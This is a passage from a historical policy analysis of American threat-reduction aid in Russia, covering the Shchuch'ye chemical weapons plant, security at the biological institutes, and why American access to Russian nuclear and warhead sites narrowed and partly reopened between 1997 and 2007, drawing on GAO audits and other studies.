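Some members of the House thought Russia's chemical weapons were more of an environmental problem for Russia than a threat to the United States. They tried to cut $53.4 million from the project for fiscal year 1999. Their argument grew stronger in April 1999, when GAO reported that the pilot plant would destroy only about 17 percent of Russia's nerve agent and, at the planned rate, would not finish until 2017, five years after the latest possible treaty deadline. Four more plants would cost Russia over $3 billion to build, and nobody had offered to pay for them.

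A State Department official told GAO that the deadline mattered less than Russia's willingness to keep going until it had destroyed everything. Congress was not persuaded. It prohibited new funding for the plant in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, and when it resumed funding in 2002 it attached conditions. As the Congressional Research Service and GAO describe them, the main conditions were that:

- Russia would spend at least $25 million a year of its own on destroying chemical weapons
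- Russia had a practical plan for destroying the stockpile and would destroy all its remaining nerve agent
- other countries would help pay for the plant
- Russia would be forthcoming with data about its stockpile

The last condition dealt with openness. American officials doubted that the 1998 declaration was accurate and complete, and their doubts were one reason the Bush administration refused in January 2002 to certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements. For eight months the Defense Department could not sign new contracts in Russia, though work under existing chemical contracts continued. For fiscal year 2003 the administration requested $133.6 million for Shchuch'ye. Congress approved $50 million and said the rest could go to chemical weapons destruction only if Russia gave a "full and accurate" account of its stockpile.

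Congress also let the president waive the conditions, at first for a year at a time, and later extended this power through 2011. The waivers let work go ahead whether or not Russia disclosed anything more. Construction began in March 2003, two years later than planned.

Congress's conditions on money and planning may have been more effective. In October 2005 the Russian government approved a plan for destroying the whole stockpile, and by then it was paying much more of the cost. But the treaty deadline was also getting closer, so it is hard to know how much the conditions contributed.

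### Fences at two depots

While the plant was blocked, Congress provided $20 million to protect the weapons where they were, and the Defense Department spent it at Kizner and Shchuch'ye. Between November 2001 and February 2002, contractors put microwave sensors and fences around 23 buildings at Kizner and 8 at Shchuch'ye, for $220,000 per depot. The fences were only about three feet high because they were mainly meant to stop animals from setting off the sensors. A second stage, begun in July 2002, added a double fence around each depot, with lights, cameras and better alarm stations.

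None of this would have stopped a dishonest employee. The department had no plans to screen staff or improve how shells were counted at any of the depots.

At Russia's chemical sites, Americans could get to the places where they needed to work. Russia usually admitted audit teams to them even while it was turning teams away from missile sites. Defense Department officials told GAO that getting access had not slowed the work and that they had obtained the information they needed. Christoff includes a photograph of an official counting shells inside a storage building at Shchuch'ye, though his account of the auditors' own visit mentions only fences, gates, alarm equipment and the perimeter.

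The three depots with aircraft bombs held 65 percent of the nerve agent. GAO asked the department to reconsider protecting them, but the department declined. The head of the Russian Munitions Agency, which was responsible for the stockpile, said he would rather have the money go to the destruction plant but did not oppose more fences. At these depots, American priorities limited the work more than Russian secrecy did.

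### Building at Shchuch'ye

The American company Parsons managed construction under the US Army Corps of Engineers and hired Russian subcontractors. When GAO's auditors visited in November 2003, they saw mostly concrete foundations. Two years later they found a finished fire station and the outer structure of Building 101, where machines were to destroy the shells.

The Americans could now spend years at a Russian chemical weapons site, but they needed Russian permission for nearly everything. Most staff had six-month visas and had to leave the country while the Russian government renewed them. This travel had cost about $3 million by November 2005. Parsons could hire only companies from a list drawn up by the Russian government and examined by a joint commission. One of these companies went bankrupt in 2005 after an executive was found to have embezzled millions of dollars. Later that year,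 the only remaining bidder for the rest of Building 101 asked for $310 million. The Defense Department had budgeted $71 million, so Parsons canceled the tender. The delay cost more than $3 million a month.

Russian inspectors also checked the Americans. In November 2005 a new Russian regulatory agency made a surprise audit of Parsons and found that it lacked permits, licenses and safety reviews. Parsons and the Defense Department had not known about these requirements but agreed to comply. By contrast, the department's auditors had to give Russia 30 days' notice of a visit.

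Russia was paying for a second destruction building, 101A, next to the American-funded Building 101. The Americans could visit 101A and received monthly progress reports, but the Russian schedule listed so few tasks that they could not easily judge how much of the work was done. They had the contracts, bids and costs for Building 101, but even there GAO found that Parsons' reports had left out almost $29 million of spending over five months.

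Destruction began in March 2009, and by September 2011 the plant had eliminated more than 2,365 tons of nerve agent. That averages about 950 tons a year, nearly twice the rate planned for the pilot plant.

### The forty-year warning

In March 2003, GAO warned that Russia might need at least 40 years to destroy its nerve agent. Russia declared on September 27, 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, and the OPCW confirmed it. This was 14 years after GAO's warning, but five years after the extended treaty deadline.

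GAO assumed in its estimate that Russia would build no more nerve agent plants, though Christoff said that additional plants would shorten the work. Under the plan at the time, trains would bring the weapons from the other four depots to Shchuch'ye, mostly over distances of more than 500 miles. Destroying 32,000 tons would have taken 64 years at 500 tons a year, or about 27 years with an expanded plant's 1,200 tons a year. GAO's estimate fell between the two. Russia's October 2005 plan called for seven plants, one for each depot, at a total cost of about $5.6 billion. By 2006 foreign governments, including the United States, had committed almost $2 billion to the effort.

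American aid therefore paid for a limited part of what Russia achieved. In their foreword to Harahan's 2014 history, Nunn and Lugar credit the program with neutralizing more than 4,129 tons of chemical weapons, about a tenth of what Russia had declared. The Defense Department hoped its investment at Shchuch'ye would encourage other countries to contribute, and many did. But Germany was already helping with the blister agent in the 1990s, and Russia had its own treaty obligation, so the American project does not fully explain the other plants.

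### What treaty inspectors could see anyway

Even without American aid, OPCW inspectors would have visited all seven depots, and the United States would have received their findings on the declared stockpile. It therefore did not need the aid program to learn where the weapons were or how many Russia had declared.

Aid did provide other information. American engineers needed the construction details of particular shells to design the machines. They tested the Russian destruction process and found a problem with it. The Americans learned from the fence projects how well Russia guarded two of the depots, and Parsons learned which local companies it could trust with the work. The Americans also began earlier, since planning for Shchuch'ye started three years before the treaty took effect.

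Washington could not learn from the aid program whether Russia had undeclared chemical weapons. Americans visited depots that Russia had declared, and routine OPCW inspections also covered declared sites. Washington put pressure on Moscow by refusing to certify Russia in 2002, but this did not give Americans access to any new sites.

Defense Department officials thought access to the chemical sites was good because Russia had declared its stockpile and OPCW inspectors were often there. This is plausible, since a depot commander who already had to admit international inspectors revealed little more by admitting an American engineer.

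### Research grants and the biological institutes

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons program, with 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted the program had existed and announced its end. By 2003 Russia had still not disclosed all the sites or the pathogens they kept. The Defense Department did not know how many biological sites in Russia needed better security, but it had a list of seven for chemical weapons.

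Americans first gained access to many of the institutes through joint research. Those who worked with scientists on grants from the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow could see the state of the buildings. Defense Department officials said they had to build relationships with an institute's managers before the managers would consider help with security. By early 2003 the two countries had joint projects at 49 biological sites, many of them former weapons facilities. The Defense Department had its own projects at 14 of these, was working on security at four, and had installed equipment at two.

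Vector and Obolensk were the largest former weapons institutes. Vector, in the Novosibirsk region, held one of the world's two declared stores of smallpox, and Obolensk, near Moscow, kept genetically engineered anthrax. The Defense Department paid for fences, electronic sensors, stronger laboratory entrances and guard facilities, and GAO's auditors saw the improvements at both institutes. The auditors also visited two sites where the department was planning security work: Golitsino, which had worked on crop diseases, and Pokrov, a veterinary vaccine plant that had once produced smallpox weapons. At Golitsino they saw examples from the pathogen collection.

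As at the chemical depots, the equipment was meant to stop intruders. Experts considered employees the greater danger, because an employee can smuggle out a tiny sample undetected and grow more almost anywhere. At one former weapons site, a lock and a string pressed into wax protected the room where the pathogens were kept. Institute officials told GAO that they knew their staff well and would notice anyone who posed a threat.

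Security work also went through the science center, because Russia would not sign the agreement that the Defense Department needed to deal with the institutes directly. In 1999 the Russian government rejected a draft agreement between the department and the Health Ministry, and it later rejected a version with the US health department. Nine Russian ministries and other bodies had authority over parts of the old program, and none could make commitments for the others. The center's staff usually paid scientists and bought laboratory equipment, and had little experience managing large construction contracts. A Russian ministry or academy also had to approve each proposal. In 2001 the Defense Department paid for extra staff to speed up the work.

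The United States caused some of the delay. The department had treated pathogens as a lower priority than other weapons and did not begin this work until 1998. By September 2002 it had committed about $14 million to biological security in Russia, less than it had committed to fences and alarms at the two chemical depots.

But money would not have opened the remaining sites. Russia refused access to four former weapons laboratories of the Defense Ministry and to a major animal disease institute of the Agriculture Ministry. The Health Ministry's antiplague system was also completely closed to American aid. Its five institutes and many field stations had been set up to study diseases such as plague and anthrax. American officials believed that the Defense Ministry's laboratories held a national collection of dangerous pathogens, including the Ebola and Marburg viruses, and feared that research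 on biological weapons was continuing there.

### Why chemistry opened and biology did not

Russia's 1998 declaration to the OPCW had made its chemical stockpile much less embarrassing, and accepting a fence at Kizner admitted nothing new. But accepting help could implicate the antiplague institutes. Defense Department officials said the Health Ministry feared that joining Cooperative Threat Reduction would imply that the institutes had taken part in the weapons program. One official said managers at other biological sites also wanted to hide their past. This fear did not keep every site closed, since Vector and Obolensk had also been weapons institutes and they accepted American fences.

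Money and the treaty deadline better explain why Russia let Americans build the destruction plant than why it let them install fences at its depots. Russia had promised to destroy 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, which it estimated would cost $3.5 billion to $5 billion, and it had to let Americans build the plant if it wanted them to pay for it. The biological institutes had no stockpile to destroy by a fixed date, so they could turn down American help and keep their pathogens for medical research. But the Munitions Agency let the Americans install the fences despite having little interest in them, so Russia did not open its depots only in return for what it wanted most.

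Another possible explanation is that biological secrets are harder to hide from a visitor. An engineer can work on the fence around a building full of shells without being let inside. At a research institute, many of the secrets are in notebooks and in what the staff know, and foreigners who work with the staff are likely to learn some of them. This may have made Russian officials more cautious, but it does not explain which institutes they opened, because the Americans could visit the ones that held the smallpox and engineered anthrax.

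Ownership fits the pattern better. The four Defense Ministry laboratories were all closed to Americans, and the one that began to open was leaving the ministry's control. In August 2002 Senator Lugar helped start talks with the managers of Kirov-200, at Strizhi, about joint research. The site's science and history were unchanged, but by early 2003 Russia had nearly finished transferring it to the Education Ministry, and American officials expected its civilian status to make security projects possible.

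The former Soviet republics of Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan signed the kind of biological agreement that Russia had refused, and American money helped destroy a huge biological weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. These countries had inherited parts of the same Soviet program but had less reason to protect its secrets. The Russian Defense Ministry may have been hiding only what its laboratories had done before 1992, or it may have been hiding work that was still going on. It would have refused access in either case, so the Americans could not tell from the refusal whether the work had continued.

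## Why access narrowed between 1997 and 2001

The Russian Defense Ministry never opened its biological laboratories to American aid, but its Navy let Americans into its stores of nuclear fuel. In February 2001, teams from the Energy Department's material protection program could enter every building that the department classed as a naval fuel site, and most of the civilian ones. At Minatom's weapons sites they could enter only about a quarter. GAO published the department's count:

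| Kind of site | Buildings needing security | Americans could enter | Americans could not enter | Complete or partial upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minatom weapons sites | 127 | 34 | 93 (73%) | 32 |
| Civilian sites | 89 | 78 | 11 (12%) | 59 |
| Naval fuel sites | 36 | 36 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 104 (41%) | 115 |

The weapons sites were the two design institutes, the four warhead assembly plants, and five plants that produced or processed uranium and plutonium. In March 2000, GAO reported that the weapons complex held more than 90 percent of the weapons-usable material in the former Soviet states, and civilian sites about 5 percent.

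Complete security systems protected 86 of Russia's 603 metric tons of such material, and partial upgrades protected another 106, together 32 percent of the total. The department had work under way on 130 tons more, but none on the remaining 280 tons or so, nearly half the total.

These figures describe one moment and do not show how many buildings Americans could enter in 1997. The department had also identified more buildings to protect. In the mid-1990s it expected to protect 80 to 100 across the former Soviet Union, but by 2000 it had identified 332, so some of the 104 closed buildings in Russia had not been counted when the program began. Delays and stoppages in the work are better evidence that access narrowed. Russia made Americans wait longer for visas, the department froze projects, and in 1999 the department stopped signing contracts at six of the most secret sites.

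Access narrowed while spending grew, so lack of money was not the cause, and money alone was not enough to secure access. GAO's figures imply that the program's spending in Russia and its neighbors rose from about $17 million in fiscal year 1996 to about $67 million in 1999. The department ended 1999 with $85.7 million unspent, partly because its teams could not get into buildings.

### Washington takes over from the laboratories

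The lab-to-lab program ended as a separate effort in 1997. Several of its protectors in the Energy Department and the White House had left around the start of President Clinton's second term. A group of mid-level department officials then pushed through a merger with the government-to-government program.

According to Talmadge, the laboratories had long expected a merger but were disturbed by how officials carried it out. The department eliminated most of the positions from which laboratory staff had influenced policy, and it stopped calling meetings of their steering committee. If a laboratory resisted the new rules, headquarters could give its work to another. Officials negotiated with their counterparts at Minatom and brought the scientists in afterward to carry out the projects. Siegfried Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, said the laboratories had gone from "the brains of the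 program" to its hands.

The officials took control partly because the law made them responsible for the money, and the program now spent more than $100 million a year. They feared that a single damning audit could lose them the support of Congress. A senior laboratory official, who regretted the change, said, "If one lab gets cancer, we all get chemotherapy." The program also needed better management. GAO found that it had no central system for tracking its finances until fiscal year 1998. Although *Renewing the Partnership* (Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo 2000) argued for putting the laboratories back in charge of policy, it credited the department with more consistent objectives and better financial tracking.

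In 1998 the department wrote one set of guidelines for all the Russian sites. Teams were to put barriers close to the material and give the most protection to whatever someone could most easily turn into a weapon. This was sensible, but it meant the Americans needed to see more than before.

The department did not consult the Russians about the guidelines and applied them to projects already under way. It froze some of these projects and canceled others. In Talmadge's account, this damaged the credibility of the scientists on both sides who had negotiated the projects. After a Russian scientist had persuaded his ministry and the FSB to accept a project, the Americans could now change its terms or drop it. The department's reviewers also dismissed the laboratories' assurances.

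### The halt of September 1999

The audit that officials feared came in September 1999 from the Department of Energy's inspector general, Gregory Friedman. According to the department's summary of the audit, the program had expanded from 9 sites in fiscal year 1994 to 53 in 1998 and had reduced the threat of theft at many of them. The press paid more attention to the waste. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Alleges Nuclear Assistance Funding Flaws* (1999) reported the finding that the program had spent nearly a million dollars securing material of little proliferation risk. The sum was a small part of the budget, but the finding embarrassed a program that, according to Bellona (1999), Congress considered one of the most successful in Russia.

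Friedman also concluded, in the passage that Talmadge quotes, that without access the department had less assurance that some upgrades were "justified, properly installed, used, and maintained".

The same month, the department suspended new work at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four warhead assembly plants. Work under existing contracts continued. Talmadge places the halt a few months after the audit, but the audit report, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Material Protection, Control, and Accounting Program* (1999), is dated September 16, and GAO dates the halt to September. Officials may have seen the findings in draft, or they may have already decided to suspend the work. The critical reviews of individual projects had begun in January.

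The department had practical reasons to insist on entry. At Sarov, the American team could not tell which buildings had received the security systems it had paid for. Elsewhere in the weapons complex, teams had to rely on site staff to install the equipment. GAO reported that one project fell behind because the Russian workers were not paid, and another because its workers did the job only in their spare time. A Russian contractor took 22 months to produce an incomplete design for one building. An American visiting every few weeks could not have paid the workers, but would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

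The department kept the halt in place even after the October 1999 agreement on assurances. Bukharin and colleagues listed the halt among the department's worst mistakes, because the United States had already signed agreements on how to do the work without entering the facilities. Talmadge reports that the halt also seemed to confirm the Russian security services' suspicion that the Americans had wanted to gather intelligence all along.

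Minatom had always closed its most sensitive buildings to Americans, but until September 1999 the department sometimes paid for work there anyway, partly to build trust that might lead to entry later. The main change that month was that the Americans were no longer willing to pay for work in buildings they couldn't enter.

The halt therefore explains the missing contracts better than it explains the lack of access. Americans could not enter 93 buildings in the weapons complex. The six sites covered by the halt had only 73 buildings on the department's list, so at least 20 of the closed buildings were at other sites, such as Mayak and Tomsk-7.

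It also does not explain why so little happened at the assembly plants before the department stopped new contracts. The two ministries had agreed in writing on assurances for those plants in the winter of 1997–98, so they had well over a year to start. In February 2001, none of the 12 buildings there had even a partial upgrade.

### Tighter control in Moscow

Russia's law on state secrets, which dates from July 1993, covers the design, construction, operation and security of buildings in the weapons complex, as well as the materials used in weapons. An American planning an alarm system therefore needed secret information from the start. The law was already in force in 1994 and 1995, when the laboratories had their greatest success, but Russian officials later applied it more strictly.

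Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Minatom, had protected the cooperation for several years. He was a known hawk and a friend of President Yeltsin, and could often persuade the security services that working with the Americans served Russia. He resigned in 1998 amid accusations of corruption. Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB that year, prime minister in August 1999 and president in 2000.

In late 1995 and 1996, before the American merger, the FSB began to limit what nuclear institutes could negotiate on their own. After 1998 it went much further. Former FSB officials took senior positions in Minatom, including in offices that supervised the material protection work, and the FSB placed its own people in the institutes as deputy directors for security. According to Talmadge, these officials tended to deny that Russia had any problem securing its material or needed outside help.

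Visas became harder to get. Americans who had visited many times now had to go through intrusive vetting and wait six weeks before each trip, so a team that heard about a broken alarm could not inspect it promptly. The Russian Foreign Ministry was also reasserting itself. Yevgeny Primakov, who became foreign minister in 1996 after many years in the intelligence services, favored more restrictions on Americans traveling to sensitive sites.

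The changes in Washington and Moscow made each other worse. Russian scientists had included the FSB in early talks. When officials took over the negotiations, they left it out of that stage, so it had less reason to support the result. The FSB also distrusted American officials more than it did American scientists.

In June 1998, Russia also canceled an arrangement that had let sites defer taxes on American nuclear security aid. One $6 million contract that GAO examined included nearly $1 million for Russian taxes. A Russian law passed in May 1999 exempted most of the aid, so the obstacle was temporary, but it made the work more expensive just as entry was becoming more difficult.

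### Did access serve American intelligence?

The FSB said it imposed the restrictions because foreign intelligence services were using scientific cooperation as cover. Russian newspapers published stories of alleged American espionage at the sites. The articles Talmadge cites, from Sarov in December 2001 and Chelyabinsk in May 2002, show what the security services were telling the public by then, but they are too late to show what the FSB knew in 1998. Talmadge presents no proven case of spying.

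The fear was much older than the cooperation. The Soviet Union had built its nuclear security partly to keep out American spies. It was also meant to keep out saboteurs, according to *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia*, a US government document from November 1994 that The Black Vault published in 2020.

Visits by American specialists gave the US government "new insights into the vast Russian nuclear complex", according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Washington learned that the material was spread more widely, and guarded less well, than it had thought. The specialists could learn this without doing anything improper, because the information they needed to design a security system was also what a foreign intelligence service would want.

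The public evidence does not support the charge that American agencies also used the visits to collect intelligence covertly, but it does not refute it either, since records of such an operation would be secret. The department did transfer $328,500 from the program to counterintelligence in fiscal years 1998 and 1999. But counterintelligence normally means protecting one's own secrets from foreign spies, and the sum was a tiny part of a budget of more than $100 million a year.

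The FSB therefore had reason for concern even if every American followed the rules. A promise not to spy would not have removed that concern, because the Americans gained the information through the work itself. Russia could limit how much they learned by admitting fewer of them, as its Navy did.

### Four Americans and the Russian Navy

In 1993 two sailors stole 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a shipyard in Murmansk. The Russians recovered the uranium, but this and other incidents convinced the Russian Navy that theft was a serious threat. In 1995 the Navy asked the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow to act as its go-between with the Americans. The institute had designed the Navy's reactors and was already working with Los Alamos, so both sides knew it.

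In February 1996, American and Russian scientists signed a protocol that called for one small, experienced American team to handle all the projects. The team had four members, each from a different laboratory. They started in May at Site 49, the Northern Fleet's main fuel store on land, two months before the two sides issued a formal statement supporting the work.

Site 49 held tens of tons of weapons-usable material, according to GAO. The Americans helped strengthen the storage building and installed cameras, alarms and radiation monitors. They also helped expand the bunker so that the fleet could bring in fuel from less secure places. The system was complete in September 1999, the month the department halted new work at the six Minatom sites.

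By early 2001, work had started at all the naval fuel sites and in 35 of their 36 buildings. Between December 1998 and February 2001, the department finished its installations only at Russian sites that handled fuel for the Navy or the icebreaker fleet.

The Russians required the Americans to keep the same team and department manager, and resisted attempts to replace them. When headquarters threatened to move work away from the leading laboratory, the staff of a powerful senator from the laboratory's home state intervened. On the Russian side, Admiral Nikolai Yurasov, who headed the Defense Ministry's inspectorate for nuclear safety, helped reduce friction with the FSB. The specialists assessed each site together before and after the work instead of holding formal inspections. Talmadge quotes an observer who thought that what the Russians volunteered made up for what the Americans lost by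 not inspecting.

In 1999 the Russian Navy asked for help with its warheads too. By January 2001 the department had begun work at 41 of 42 naval warhead sites, but the Navy had let the Americans enter only seven. At other sites they drove past, parked nearby or walked up to the perimeter. They confirmed the work from photographs, written certificates and the visits the Navy allowed.

The naval warhead sites were about as closed to the department's staff as Minatom's weapons buildings. Work went ahead at the naval sites because the department accepted substitutes for entry, which it had refused to do for new work at Sarov and Snezhinsk in September 1999. The difference may be partly justified, because fences and guard towers at a warhead site are easier to check from outside than material accounts in a laboratory. But the department clearly considered it possible to protect a place its staff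 could not enter.

### Did the easy sites simply come first?

Talmadge rejects the explanation that cooperation slowed because the two countries began with easy sites and then ran out of them. The laboratories started at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, which were among the most secret places in Russia. She adds that cooperation later declined at easy sites as well as difficult ones.

Her argument works less well for buildings than for sites, because she counts a site as reached once work has begun anywhere in it. By February 2001, after more than six years of cooperation, only 5 of the 40 buildings at Sarov, 7 of 21 at Snezhinsk and 1 of 18 at Mayak had complete or partial upgrades. The laboratories had entered the most secret cities early but had worked in only some of the buildings there, and at Snezhinsk they had begun with research reactors.

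Department officials also told GAO that they had concentrated on civilian research sites early on, partly because Russia admitted Americans to them more readily. Other reasons included thefts at some of these sites and their locations around Moscow and St. Petersburg. The department finished work at eleven small civilian sites in 1998. Some slowdown was therefore likely, whoever managed the program, once most of the remaining work was in large, secret plants. The shift to these plants does not explain why the department canceled projects already under way or why visas took longer.

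### Kosovo, Iran and a stronger Russian state

Relations between the two governments also deteriorated. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo from March to June 1999, and Russia strongly opposed the campaign. The war may have strengthened officials who already wanted less cooperation, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the narrower access. Russia began refusing entry to Defense Department audit teams in 1999, but the FSB had tightened its controls well before the war. That same year, Russia extended the umbrella agreement for American aid, its negotiators accepted the agreement on assurances, and its Navy asked Americans to help protect warheads. Talmadge does not mention Kosovo in her account.

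A dispute over Iran had a more direct effect. By early 2001 the United States had suspended talks on an arrangement for moving Russia's material into fewer buildings, to put pressure on Russia over its nuclear cooperation with Iran. Minatom would not name the buildings it planned to empty until the arrangement was in place. The suspension therefore held up America's own security program, and the department risked paying to protect buildings that would soon hold no material.

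The recovery of the Russian state fits the timing better than Kosovo does. In the early 1990s, ministries were fighting over their responsibilities, and Mikhailov could decide matters involving foreign visitors largely on his own. By the end of the decade, the FSB and the Foreign Ministry could enforce rules that had existed for years. The state was still weak in some respects: the economy collapsed in August 1998, and nuclear sites could not afford to maintain their new equipment. The collapse made American money more valuable to the institutes, but they no longer decided whom to admit.

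Talmadge also describes tighter control in Moscow, but she gives more weight to the American side, where officials took over work that scientists had been doing well. Bukharin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2000, but Talmadge relies heavily on their work, so the two accounts are not independent. Hecker, one of her main witnesses, had led one of the laboratories that lost influence.

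There is good evidence for parts of her account. The department did sideline the laboratories, impose its guidelines without consulting the Russians, and continue the halt after signing an agreement that offered a way around it. But central management alone was not enough to close a site, because the same officials and guidelines applied to sites that stayed open. GAO mentions two sensitive uranium-processing sites in the weapons complex where American teams had physical access and expected to finish work in 2001. The department's reviewers also assessed the two main naval fuel stores on land and judged that the new systems had greatly reduced the risk of theft.

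Access most likely narrowed because of these causes together. The FSB was gaining power and would probably have restricted access to warhead design and assembly buildings whoever managed the American side. The department made those restrictions harder to overcome by removing the people the Russians trusted and then rejecting the substitutes those people had negotiated. The evidence does not show how much more work the laboratories could have done in those buildings had they stayed in charge.

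### What the naval program can prove

The naval program worked in the same country, in the same years and under the same secrecy law, so bad relations and a stronger FSB did not have to end cooperation at every sensitive military site. But the Navy differed from Minatom in other ways, so the program's success is not proof that a small team of scientists would have gained access to the warhead assembly plants.

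The Russian Navy had asked for help, and it got a larger fuel store as well as alarms. Department officials told GAO that thefts had made the Navy take security seriously. Talmadge doubts that the thefts explain much, because thefts at other Russian sites did not have the same effect. But one of those sites, the Luch plant, was among many under a large ministry, whereas the Navy's commanders could order improvements across the fleet.

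The Navy's secrets were also different, since a reactor fuel assembly probably reveals much less about a warhead than the parts handled at an assembly plant. Where the Navy did have warheads, it mostly kept the Americans outside.

The fuel program was small enough to escape much attention. It received less than 10 percent of the money for nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999, and Talmadge thinks this gave officials in Washington and Moscow less reason to fight for control of it. Minatom's weapons sites had several times as many buildings and most of the material, so a program there could hardly have gone unnoticed for long.

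The figure of 100 percent access includes the Kurchatov Institute, which had admitted Americans since 1994. The department counted it as a naval fuel site, and 13 of the 36 buildings were there. Without it, the comparison is between 23 naval buildings and 127 in the weapons complex.

The department tried to copy the naval model. By March 2000 it had proposed limiting visits to the sensitive weapons sites to about 30 named American experts, with no more than five on any trip. The program's director also suggested a workshop at an American facility to show the Russians what access the teams would need. Minatom had not replied when GAO published its report that month. By February 2001 the two sides had a draft agreement on wider access, which American agencies were still reviewing.

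## Partial reopening after 2001 and the end of cooperation

In September 2001 the Energy Department and Minatom signed the access agreement they had drafted by February. It specified which Americans could visit the weapons complex, how often and for how long, but it did not open any new buildings. The department said in April 2002 that the agreement would let it start work in several buildings it had been unable to enter, but Christoff, reporting for GAO in March 2003, found that this had not happened. American and Russian officials both told GAO that the agreement had done little and in some cases had reduced access. When Minatom kept GAO's auditors out of Novosibirsk and most of Mayak in July 2002, it pointed out that their names were not on the agreed list.

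By January 2003 the department had finished work in 14 of the 133 weapons complex buildings on its list. It had entered, or expected to enter, 35 of the buildings and had no access to the other 98, or 74 percent, almost the same share as two years earlier. At the civilian and naval fuel sites together, it had finished work in 85 of 110 buildings. It had not begun work at any of the four warhead assembly plants, although it had expected to start there in fiscal year 2001.

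More money did not change this. Congress gave the program $101.1 million for protecting Russian material in fiscal year 2001 and $163.3 million in 2002, then added $150 million after the September 11 attacks. The department moved its target date for protecting all the material up from 2010 to 2008. But its teams had few new buildings to work on, so the share of spending that went to securing buildings fell from 72 percent in 1993–2000 to 43 percent in 2001 and 2002. The rest paid for things like secure transport, guards' equipment and the upkeep of existing systems. The department told GAO that it was signing more contracts with Minatom. GAO replied that many of these were small, and that a contract could pay for work that did not protect any building.

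A few sites did open further. Russia readmitted the Americans to a civilian site where they had suspended work in 1999 for lack of access. At Mayak, the amount of protected material rose from 15 to 28 metric tons. At the Novosibirsk plant that turned the auditors away, the department's teams had enough access to replace nine dilapidated storage buildings with one new building. Russia was more willing to admit builders than the people checking on their work, as it had been at missile sites since 1999.

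### Visits to warhead sites

The Russian Defense Ministry, which had kept Americans out of its warhead depots in the 1990s, began to let them in. In the spring of 2002 Russia approved a law that allowed visits, and in February 2003 the ministry and the US Defense Department agreed on procedures. Until then the ministry had admitted Americans to two sites, so that they could demonstrate how they would assess and improve security. The new agreement gave them limited access to sites where the ministry asked for help. The Defense Department had already signed an $83 million contract for full security systems at eight depots.

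These visits let Americans design the systems and confirm the installation before paying for it. They needed to see the perimeter, the entrances and the guard buildings, where most of the equipment would go. According to Christoff, they did not ask to enter the bunkers because they were installing very little there. They could therefore check the fences without learning how many warheads a site held. Access to Minatom's vaults was harder to get because the Energy Department wanted to confirm what material they held.

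The Energy Department had made more progress with the Russian Navy. By January 2003 it had improved security at 33 naval warhead sites and visited 24 of them, some as many as four times. Two years earlier the Navy had let Americans enter only seven. Christoff does not say how far inside the Americans got on the later visits. American officials thought the Navy might be more comfortable with the Energy Department's civilian experts than the depots' commanders were with American military personnel. They also thought Russian law might treat the depots as more sensitive than the naval sites.

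In January 2003 the United States put limits on aid to sites with deployed weapons, which cut back this work because most of the Navy's sites had such weapons. The Energy Department dropped its plans for full security systems at many sites where it had already installed basic protection.

### The Bratislava summit

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin met in Bratislava, Slovakia, in February 2005 and issued a joint statement on nuclear security. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) credits the summit with setting the end of 2008 as the deadline for security improvements in Russia and with adding more sites. The Energy Department had already chosen 2008 as its target for nuclear material, but the Defense Department had been planning to finish the warhead depots in 2010. The summit also committed Putin to the deadline, which gave Russian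 officials more reason to arrange the visits.

After the summit, Russia offered access to 15 more warhead sites. The Defense Department took on eight and the Energy Department seven. In February 2007, GAO reported that the two departments had improved security at 62 warhead sites and planned to finish 35 more by the end of 2008. However, 45 of the 62 were temporary sites, such as the points where warheads moved between trains and trucks, and work at most of the permanent depots was still to come.

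In June 2005 the Energy Department and Rosatom, the agency that had replaced Minatom, also signed a plan for 20 nuclear material sites. Department officials told GAO that they now had access to almost all the buildings in the plan. They had made progress at some sensitive buildings by accepting alternatives to going inside, such as remote video monitoring.

By the fall of 2006 the department counted 92 of the 124 buildings in the weapons complex as "secured", a word it used even for buildings that had received only rapid upgrades. It had finished installing the full systems, which include most of the protection against theft by employees, in 41 of the 92. This was still a large increase from 14 in 2003, although the department had changed how it counted buildings since then.

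### Two plants that refused all help

The plan did not include two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, which the Energy Department believed held hundreds of tons of weapons-usable material. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials some of the most sensitive American sites, including the Pantex assembly plant, but Rosatom would not let Americans see the equivalent Russian plants. Rosatom also rejected proposals that required less access, and even offers of help that required none. It told the department it was not interested in working together at these sites.

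Russia's demand for equal treatment and the Energy Department's insistence on entry had both been obstacles to earlier work. The visit to Pantex and the offer of help without entry removed them, but Rosatom still refused. By then it apparently did not want American involvement at these plants on any terms. The same offers might have succeeded in 1998, when Minatom was still open to assurances at the plants.

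### Checking the equipment afterward

The Americans also needed to return after installation to check whether the equipment still worked. In 2002 Congress told the Energy Department to prepare Russia to pay for maintaining its nuclear material security by January 2013, a deadline it later moved to January 2018. But when GAO reported in 2007, neither American department had agreed with the Russian Defense Ministry on follow-up visits to 44 permanent warhead depots.

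Equipment at one nuclear material site had already deteriorated without such visits. The Energy Department finished its work there in 1998, and Russia kept the department's staff out from 1999 until 2002. When they returned that September, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 on repairs. The case does not show how common such neglect was. The neglect came soon after Russia's economic collapse of 1998, and the department had made no plans for maintaining the system.

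The department had also developed a video system that would let Russian officials check whether guards were at their posts and staff were following procedures. Rosatom refused to install it, and the five sites that had it by the fall of 2006 were all outside Rosatom. The department had bought the equipment in advance and was paying to store 367 unused cameras.

GAO's own auditors had even less access than in 2002. After they arrived in Russia for the 2007 review, Rosatom told them they could not visit any of its facilities, including some GAO had visited for earlier reviews, because they were not on a list of 185 approved Americans. The auditors went to four research and teaching institutes outside Rosatom instead.

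In September 2006 Rosatom's deputy head said Russia no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security. But officials at three of the four institutes told GAO they worried about paying for maintenance once American money stopped. Both views could be right, because the Russian government was richer but did not regularly fund security at some of these institutes.

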